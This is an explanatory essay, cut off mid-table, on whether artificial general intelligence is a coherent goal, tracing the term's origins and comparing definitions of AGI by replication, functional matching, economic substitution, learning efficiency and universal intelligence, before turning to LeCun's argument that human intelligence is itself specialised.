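# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent goal?

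## Where the term AGI came from and what a coherent goal requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability, one that could reason, plan, learn and use language across all the subjects people handle. OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China both say they are trying to build it. People who use the term agree on breadth but disagree about whether the machine must match an average adult or the best expert in every field. They also disagree about whether good results by any method are enough, or whether the machine must learn, or even feel, as people do. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, wrote that AI researchers hotly debate whether the term "means anything coherent at all".

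The debate became pressing in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia each said that AGI was here, while critics still called the term empty (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The two sides often agree about what the systems can do (Aguilera Briones, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026), so more test results may not settle who is right.

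### From the Dartmouth proposal to narrow AI

The ambition to build AGI is some forty years older than the term. In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the plan on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This means both that someone can write down exactly what goes on when a person learns a word or forms a concept, and that a machine can then follow that description.

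The conjecture also treats the features of intelligence separately. The proposal's seven headings include language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought, and the four men hoped for a significant advance on one or more of these problems within the summer. They did not set a test for intelligence as a whole or say when a machine would have enough of the features to count as generally intelligent.

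Researchers of that generation expected the whole to follow fairly soon anyway. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* quotes a forecast that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made in 1965, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

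Researchers instead built narrow AI, systems that each do one task or a small family of tasks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives the examples of recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* likewise describes the decades after Dartmouth as a period when chess programs and diagnostic systems improved but humanlike intelligence proved elusive. The standard example of narrow AI is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess.

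Generality, the quality Deep Blue lacked, is the breadth of tasks a system can handle or learn. It is separate from how well the system does each task, though people often confuse the two. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were broad but unskilled. They could produce text on nearly any subject, but it was barely coherent.

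### Two coinages

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper is mostly about arms races between states that can manufacture weapons molecule by molecule, and it discusses AI as a second technology that could have the same effect. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant systems at least roughly as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Google DeepMind researchers left out the words "industrial or military" when they quoted this definition in 2026. Such a system need not copy the brain or be conscious, but it must be able to take over from people in work such as running a mine,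 flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Gubrud also doubted that machines would ever be equal to people, and expected AI to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

Hardly anyone noticed the phrase. About five years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to around 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, gives the date as 2001.

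The editors could have used "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, but it implied that other AI was weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the view that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" usefully recalled the *g* factor, the single underlying ability that some psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel recognized that no real system will ever be totally general, but settled for the word as the best available.

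The two coinages meant different things. Gubrud deliberately left consciousness out of his definition. Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, which Toner reproduces from the first page of their book, described a program that controls itself autonomously and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". A machine that ran every factory on Earth without an inner life would satisfy Gubrud's definition and fail theirs. The disagreement over what AGI requires therefore began before most people had heard the term.

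Goertzel helped build a research community around the label, with a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008. Many researchers turned out to hold such ambitions privately but keep quiet for fear of harming their reputations. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel explained that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to one favoured method, whereas the conferences separated the goal from the method and welcomed every approach. This probably helped recruitment, but it also meant that people could join without agreeing on what would count as success.

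Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the term AGI to Scientific American as an attempt to return the field to its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it divided colleagues into those doing the real work and those wasting their time on games. Some of the "narrow" work later helped to advance machine intelligence more broadly.

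The meaning of AGI has shifted since technology companies adopted the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use it to mean superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Breadth, which is what the word "general" refers to, now gets the least attention.

### One target, one moment of arrival

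Most public talk about AGI follows what can be called the moonshot framing, which treats AGI as a single distant target that people either reach or miss. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes developers racing toward an endpoint they expect to be a critical turning point. Burnell and colleagues call AGI a "critical milestone" and think a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans would mark a historic moment.

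This framing depends on two assumptions. The first is that everyone is working toward the same goal, and that the goal doesn't change as they get closer. The second is that there is a particular day when AGI is first achieved.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both. Their May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AGI is not a milestone*, compares AGI with the Manhattan Project, whose milestone was building an atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that it had succeeded, because "an explosion epitomizes observability", and the bomb had immediate effects on the war and then on the world order. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI has neither property, because no particular level of capability stands out as the one that matters and the economic effects of any level will take decades to spread.

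The assumptions can also fail separately. "Every adult in the country can read" is a reasonably fixed target, but it comes true gradually, so historians could disagree about the year it was met. A company's announcement, by contrast, has an exact date even when nobody agrees on what the date marks.

In the alternative picture, AI advances one ability at a time. Machines pass people at arithmetic, decades later at chess, and later still at some kinds of programming, while other abilities lag. Whether this picture conflicts with the moonshot framing depends on how evenly the abilities advance. Toner points out that if AI had climbed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, a machine would have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Real systems are far above human level on some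 tasks and below it on others, so a machine may meet one definition years before it meets the next. By 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told an interviewer that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time" and that two people would probably not agree even on the year.

Someone could still draw a threshold across the frontier of machine ability, just as the law treats people as adults from a particular birthday even though they mature gradually. The legal line is useful because lawmakers had a reason to want one and everyone knows where it is. Whoever drew the line for machines would have to explain why it belongs there, and "human level" is not an explanation by itself. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

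### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether AGI is a coherent goal may be asking any of these:

- Meaning: does the term pick out something definite?
- Feasibility: can anybody build that thing?
- Recognition: if somebody built it, could anyone tell?
- Worth: is it a good thing to aim at?

A goal can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, nearly everyone thinks "cure cancer" is a worthwhile goal, but its meaning is unclear. Cancer is a family of more than a hundred diseases, doctors already cure most cases of some of them, and "cure" could mean that every patient survives or only that most do. Oncologists can still make progress because in practice each of them works on something much more specific, such as leukaemia in children.

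A more definite goal is that every patient with a certain type of breast tumour lives as long as she would have lived without it. The meaning is clear enough, but success is hard to confirm. Breast cancer can come back after twenty years, so confirmation would take a generation. Doctors therefore use a quicker measure, very often the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Replacing a concept with a test whose result anyone can check is called operationalisation. It makes agreement easier, but the result can be misleading. If screening finds the tumour two years sooner, more patients will pass the five-year mark even if none of them lives any longer.

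Alan Turing did something similar for machines in 1950. According to Aguilera Briones, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which was hard to define, with an imitation game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. People can check the result of this game. Narayanan and Kapoor object that engineers keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike inner workings the tests were supposed to reveal, which is the same five-year problem.

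A phrase can look definite without having a definite meaning. Aguilera Briones gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Each way of filling in these details sets a different threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly recommends that decision-makers treat AGI as a family of related concepts rather than one threshold.

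How much this matters depends on what the goal is for. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which you can walk towards well enough from far away. In the early 2000s, when every existing system was narrow, "general" gave researchers a clear direction. Toner argues that it no longer does, because the best systems are now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. On this view, AGI could have been a sensible research goal in 2002 and still be a hopeless contract term in 2026.

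Whether AGI is feasible depends on what the term means. Gubrud's definition requires only that machines be able to take over human work, however they function internally. A definition that also requires human ways of thinking, or feelings, is harder to meet, and evidence that engineers have met Gubrud's definition does little to show whether they can meet the stricter one. Even when the definition is clear, people may be unable to tell whether a system meets it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor grant that such systems would unquestionably be impactful, but they argue that no laboratory could establish that a system meets this standard, because the answer depends on how the rest of the economy adopts it. Observers could therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect.

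Worth is the most independent of the four. The atomic bomb was a definite goal that physicists could reach, and the world could see that they had reached it, but people still argue about whether anyone should have tried.

A definition still has to come first, because nobody can judge whether AGI is buildable, recognisable or desirable without saying what it is. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI is achieved, near or even possible to people using different definitions without saying so. Someone who calls AGI impossible may be picturing a machine that thinks the way a brain does, while someone who says it already exists may be picturing a program that can make a decent attempt at any written question, in which case their claims don't contradict each other.

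## What the goal can mean: five families of definition

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of five families, which differ in what a machine has to do to qualify. It may have to think the way people do, get the same results as people, take over their paid work, learn new skills as efficiently as they do, or do well in every situation that a computer could simulate. Aguilera Briones also counts five families, but leaves out the first and last of these and treats graded scales and batteries of psychological tests as separate families.

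### Replication

A machine satisfies a replication definition if it reproduces the processes of human thought as well as the results. Such a definition is incomplete unless it specifies how close the copy must be. An engineer could copy a brain neuron by neuron, or write a program that follows the same steps of reasoning as a person but runs on different hardware. The Dartmouth researchers had in mind copying the steps of reasoning. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted the machine to have feelings as well, which a program might lack even if it followed the same steps.

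Replication is a minority view among people who define AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) reviews nine prominent definitions and finds that most concern what a machine can accomplish. The best-known statement of the opposite view, which philosophers call "strong AI", comes from John Searle, who described it in 1980 in order to reject it. Morris et al. also read Gubrud's 1997 definition as partly about processes, since it requires machines to rival the brain in complexity and speed. That reading seems a stretch, because complexity and speed concern how much processing a machine does, not whether it is the same processing as the brain's.

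The best reason to care about processes comes from a thought experiment. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block both argued that a machine could appear intelligent without being so, perhaps by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The table would be impossible to build, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But it is logically possible, and a machine that used it would pass any test of conversation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reply that they do not care what a system looks like on the inside if it really does perform well in a wide range of situations.

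If the copy has to be conscious, nobody can check that it is, because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

### Functional matching

Functional matching requires a machine to equal human results on a set of cognitive tasks, by whatever internal means. Shane Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes a similar wording from Google, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It also quotes a stricter one from Microsoft, which describes the usual idea of AGI as matching people at *all* tasks.

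Morris and colleagues, who worked with Legg at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a grid. One axis measures performance against people, and the other classes systems as either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

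| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
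| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A system's level is the minimum it reaches on *most* tasks, so it can perform far above that level on some tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were at Level 2 for short essays and simple code but at Level 1 for mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Level 1 overall. This rating is little help in judging the much stronger models of 2026.

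The grid places several rival definitions at different levels of one scale. Morris and colleagues reckon that Legg's definition corresponds roughly to Level 2 and OpenAI's to Level 4. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, were in effect using Level 1 as the threshold. But the grid only reconciles definitions that differ in degree. Some people think AGI must be conscious, and none of the levels includes that requirement.

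The grid also does not define "most". Morris and colleagues did not publish a list of tasks, and they declined to specify what share a system must pass, except that it would be very high and probably below 100%. They said testers could refute a claim that a system is general by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. Testers would keep adding new tasks, and a system that continued to pass nearly all of them would count as general for practical purposes.

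According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the two-valued measure of generality because it counts both a system that has mastered a tenth of human tasks and one that has mastered just under the required share as narrow, despite the enormous difference between them. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into several levels.

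### Economic substitution

Definitions in this family compare machines with humans at paid work. The most influential is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter does not define any of these words, though nearly all of them affect which systems would count as AGI.

"Highly autonomous" could describe what a system is able to do or what people let it do. Morris and colleagues distinguish the two. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from people doing everything to AI acting alone, and point out that users may sensibly choose less autonomy than a system could handle. If the Charter means the autonomy people allow, a government could indefinitely prevent any system from counting as AGI by requiring a human to sign off on every decision.

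"Systems" is plural, so a collection of specialised machines might qualify even if no single one of them is general.

"Outperform" means doing better, so a machine that exactly matched human workers would not meet the definition. But the Charter does not say whether better means more accurate, faster or cheaper. If a translation program made twice as many mistakes as a professional but cost a thousandth as much, many customers would switch to it even though its translations were worse. The Charter also does not say whether "humans" means average workers in each occupation or the best ones.

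What "most" means depends on whether one counts jobs or wages. In a country with 40 office workers who earn £60,000 each and 60 manual workers and carers who earn £30,000 each, a machine that outperformed all the office workers would cover 40% of the jobs but 57% of the wages. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, weights jobs by pay in his threshold for what he calls transformative AI. An AI agent would have to be able to get itself hired for half of all jobs, weighted this way, without the employer knowing what it was.

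"Economically valuable" leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. It also makes the target move, because when a machine does a job very cheaply, the price of that job falls and people earn their living from whatever machines still do badly. Nobody now earns a wage by doing long division, for example. A machine that outperformed people at most of the work of 2018 might therefore never outperform them at most of the work of its own day. Aguilera Briones mentions a version common among forecasters that avoids this by fixing the list of jobs. It requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has done so.

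"Work" in OpenAI's definition presumably includes plumbing and nursing, which would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentions autonomy or work. The company's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. In 2026 Sam Altman issued new principles that gave AGI less prominence than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

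The case for an economic definition is that it measures something people care about. Most people will notice AI when it changes their jobs, whether or not psychologists consider it intelligent. The case against is that a machine can replace a worker for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as being cheap and able to run around the clock.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

We can safely conclude that a woman who plays chess very well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have learned it with some general ability that she could have used to learn other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for a machine, because its designers may have put the skill there. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can give it as much skill at a task as they like. On this view, the intelligence behind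 a chess program belongs largely to the people who wrote it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over some chosen range of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

$$\text{the expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is how well the system does after training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the solution that works in the test differs from anything training and the system's original design already supply. Priors are the share of the solution that was in the system from the start, and experience is the amount of new, relevant information it took in during training. The full formula averages over the range of tasks, weighting each by how much we value it.

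For example, suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and become equally good at it. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.1 of experience and the other needs 0.7. If the difficulty is the same for both, the quick learner scores four times as much, because its denominator is 0.2 and the slow learner's is 0.8.

Under this formula, a machine that could already do every human job when it left the factory would score close to zero for intelligence, because its generalisation difficulty would be close to zero on every job. It would still be an AGI by the Charter's definition. Chollet accepts that high skill and high intelligence are different things.

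The formula gives a quantity but no threshold for AGI. A definition of AGI would have to add one, such as "learns as efficiently as a person, over as wide a range of tasks". To make such comparisons fair, Chollet proposes tests that rely only on knowledge humans seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that some things have goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. The ARC puzzles are his attempt at such a test.

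The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan has a looser definition in the same family. He defines AGI as AI that can *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can, but he doesn't specify how much practice it may need. A system that needed a million games to learn what a child learns in ten could meet Shanahan's definition but would score poorly on Chollet's measure.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet might not disagree, since he offers his definition as useful, not as the only true one.

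### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not mention people at all. They collected some seventy informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter then wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

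- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program, or a person pushing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
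- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. The total can never exceed 1, so no single environment can swamp the others.
- E is the set of all environments with such a cap that a computer could in principle simulate.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1,024 times less.
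- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments get more weight because intelligence involves expecting simple patterns. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A polynomial with five terms also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but a person who answered 58 would be marked wrong.

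Deep Blue does badly by this measure because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They don't know how a human would score. People might not do especially well in environments picked from the whole mathematical range, because much of the brain specialises in handling signals from the eyes and ears. AIXI, a hypothetical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before each move, gets the highest possible score.

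Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require knowing K for each environment. To show that a program is the shortest one that does a certain job, one has to rule out all the shorter ones. Running them is not enough, because some will run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. One can keep finding shorter descriptions of an environment without ever knowing whether a still shorter one exists. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) therefore suggests weighting environments by how quickly a computer can generate them, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a way to estimate the score of real programs.

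Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against the definition, because defining a thing and testing for it are separate tasks. They compare the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define randomness properly and accept that the tests are imperfect. This is a good answer for a theorist, but it does not help someone who has to decide whether a particular machine is an AGI.

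A different problem, in the definition itself, is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes each K by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and admit they have no elegant solution.

### Six hard cases

Some awkward examples show how much the families differ. The first two are a pocket calculator and a chess engine. The brain emulation faithfully simulates one person's neurons but runs a thousand times slower than the brain. The specialist team is a collection of programs behind a single interface. Each program has fixed abilities, but together they cover nearly every subject. The office system does most office work and can learn during the day, but it restarts from the same state every morning. The last example is a brilliant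 woman who cannot move and communicates through a brain implant. She is not artificial, but a definition of general intelligence should still classify her sensibly.

Universal intelligence and learning efficiency come without a pass mark, so the table uses a typical person's score.

| Case | Replication | Functional matching | Economic substitution | Learning efficiency | All environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
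| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | No: superhuman but narrow | No | No: its skill is fixed | No |
| Slow brain emulation | Yes, if copying neurons is enough | Yes, if nobody times the tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist team | Probably not | Yes, unless it must learn new skills | Yes, if it covers enough work | No | No |
| Office system | No | Disputed | Depends on how one counts "most" | Depends on what it can learn in a day | Doubtful |
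| Brilliant person who cannot move | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The two narrow machines are the only ones that all the families classify the same way. The slow emulation and the specialist team even get opposite results. If any program has a human mind, the emulation does, but it would need eleven months to get through an eight-hour working day. The team could put most of the workforce out of a job and still be unable to play a card game that was new to all its programs. The definitions therefore describe different goals, not stricter and looser versions of one, and a laboratory could reach one of them without getting much closer to another.

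Speed does not affect the emulation's score under either formula. Chollet leaves it out, though he notes that one could add it, and in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment does not change until the agent acts. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from the ten mental faculties they test, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is of no use.

The specialist team could count as one system or as many. Burnell and colleagues would test it as a whole because the brain has modules too, although they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Under the replication definition, whether the team qualifies depends on one's theory of the mind. If the mind is a large collection of specialised programs, as Marvin Minsky thought, the team might be closer to a person than it looks.

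The office system is the hardest case and the most like real products. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills but do not say how long it must keep them. Burnell and colleagues think a truly adaptive system should retain what it learns. In Chollet's formula, the learner starts afresh on every new task, so forgetting overnight doesn't matter for tasks that take an afternoon to learn, but it rules out those that take months, like playing the violin. Legg and Hutter's environments can go on indefinitely, and the office system would lose reward wherever success depends on much earlier events.

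The woman who cannot move meets the definitions that concern thinking. She would fail a test proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. She also doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but neither does anyone else, because nobody has ever outperformed other people at most kinds of work.

### When the inside of the machine matters

Of the five definitions, replication places the strictest requirements on how a machine works. A program could match people on every test ever devised and still fail because it didn't reach its answers the way people do. To build a machine that passes, engineers would need either a correct theory of human thought or a brain scan good enough that they could do without the theory.

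However, a system could meet the replication definition while accomplishing very little. A perfect copy of an average person would have average abilities, and if it ran slowly it couldn't hold down a job.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a machine works. Stockfish beats every human chess player and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the leading scientists, though neither works the way human experts think. A translator can lose her clients to a program however it works. So even a completely successful argument against replication does not rule out machines outperforming people at everything people do.

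The workings of a system still matter as evidence, because testers can try only a small sample of tasks and want to know how the system will do on the rest. This is fairly easy to predict for people because, as Chollet says of chess players, we know roughly how they acquired their skills. If researchers could show that a machine had acquired its skills in a similar way, they could draw similar conclusions about untested tasks. Morris and colleagues exclude processes from their definition, but allow that research into the internal workings of neural networks may one day make those processes measurable.

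### Which human?

Four of the five families compare machines with people, at least once they include a pass mark, and the choice of people alone can change the verdict. Fletcher and Khan point out that the companies' definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a human picked at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat "the smartest humans" at all cognitive skills.

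A system's level depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that translates from Finnish into English better than 30% of the people who know both languages falls short of Level 2. If they compared the same program with adults in general, it would reach Level 4, because fewer than one person in a thousand speaks Finnish and the program would therefore outperform more than 99.9% of adults.

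Burnell and colleagues choose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This excludes many people, but the group is clearly defined, and anyone can recruit such a sample. Testers must then decide which tools the volunteers may use. Burnell and colleagues would give them the same tools as the machine, because a history quiz taken with a search engine does not measure memory.

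Even specifying precisely which person a machine must match does not settle whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim if outperforming that adult on a suitable selection of tasks was enough, but not under the scored definition of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires matching the same adult in every main area of ability.

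The requirement to match people in every area is stricter than it sounds, because a machine with exactly the abilities of a typical person would fail it. Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the human median on all ten of their faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. Only half of the human sample can be above the median on any one faculty. If the ten were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it is certainly less than half.

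## Whether human intelligence is general at all

Definitions of AGI that compare machines with people are mostly based on the assumption that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks it is not. If he is right, a machine with the breadth of human ability would also be specialized, and calling it AGI would be misleading.

LeCun co-wrote the fullest statement of the argument, which appeared in February 2026. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reason roughly as follows:

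1. Evolution shaped human abilities for the problems that mattered to our ancestors' survival.
2. People do badly at many tasks outside that range, even after a lifetime of practice.
3. People rarely notice this, because the tasks they can think of are mostly ones they can do.
4. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and only seems general from the inside.
5. A goal defined by human abilities is therefore not a general one.

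### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues support the claim about evolution with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is harder to program than chess, although people find walking easier. Walking is complex, but it feels effortless because natural selection refined it for so long. Our sense of which tasks are easy mostly reflects what our ancestors needed to do.

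The main evidence that people do badly outside their range comes from chess. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, is objectively any good, since programmers can write software that beats him without much difficulty. They say he only looks good compared with other people. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat them at chess. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people play badly because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

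Chess is a strange example of limited human generality, because losing to a machine at chess shows a lack of skill at one task, not a lack of breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues could rightly reply that a measure of breadth needs a pass mark, since someone who does a task badly enough can't really do it. But if the pass mark were the best machine's performance, people would become less general whenever someone released a better chess engine.

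LeCun gave a more interesting example in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that the patient would never learn to see properly, even if the operation took place in infancy. His reason is that neurons in the visual part of the brain connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points of the scene would now arrive far apart.

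Nobody has tried this, but it illustrates an inductive bias, which is a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The brain favours patterns among neighbouring points, which is useful because neighbouring points in the real world usually belong to the same object. Even if the visual cortex can't solve the task, people might be able to solve it with engineering. Neighbouring points tend to be similarly bright, so the patient's engineers could write a program that compares the signals over many scenes, works out which fibres used to be neighbours, and puts them back in order.

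LeCun then turned to counting. Treat each fibre as simply on or off, and imagine training someone to say yes to some patterns and no to the rest. With three fibres there are 8 patterns, and therefore 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to divide them into yes and no. With a million fibres the number of ways is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

and the visual cortex can manage only a minuscule fraction of them. LeCun concluded that we are "ridiculously specialized".

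The count is correct, but it applies to every physical object. A brain or computer that stores *n* bits can be in at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so nobody can set it up to compute more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> different functions. To cover every possible function, it would have to store 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> bits, a number with about 300,000 digits and far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By this standard a person is hardly more general than a thermostat, which suggests that the standard does not measure what people mean by generality.

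Nearly all of the missing functions are also noise. They follow no rule, so the shortest way to describe one is to list its answers, and intelligence doesn't help with looking up random answers. LeCun agrees that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. The interesting question is how many tasks with real patterns are beyond us, and we can't learn that from the number of missing functions.

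LeCun thinks there may be whole families of tasks that no human has ever thought of. He compared our situation to the way physicists describe a gas. They measure its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the unknown motion of the individual molecules as heat. That motion might have a strong structure that we are not equipped to perceive.

This is possible, and obviously nobody can give an example. However, Goldfeder and colleagues go too far when they say that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Each human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice it in daily life, but a child can find it with two dots on a sheet of paper. Similarly, people discovered radio waves and the ultrasonic calls of bats, which they cannot sense. These discoveries don't show how much remains hidden, but they do show that people can learn about things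 they cannot perceive.

### The No Free Lunch theorems

LeCun says there can never be a completely general intelligence, citing the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. According to the theorems, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems of a given type.

A tiny example shows why. A bush has small, medium and large berries, and each size is either safe or poisonous. A forager already knows about the small and medium berries and has to guess about the large ones. A sensible forager guesses that the large berries are like the medium ones. A perverse forager guesses the opposite. There are eight possible bushes:

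| Small | Medium | Large | Sensible guess | Perverse guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
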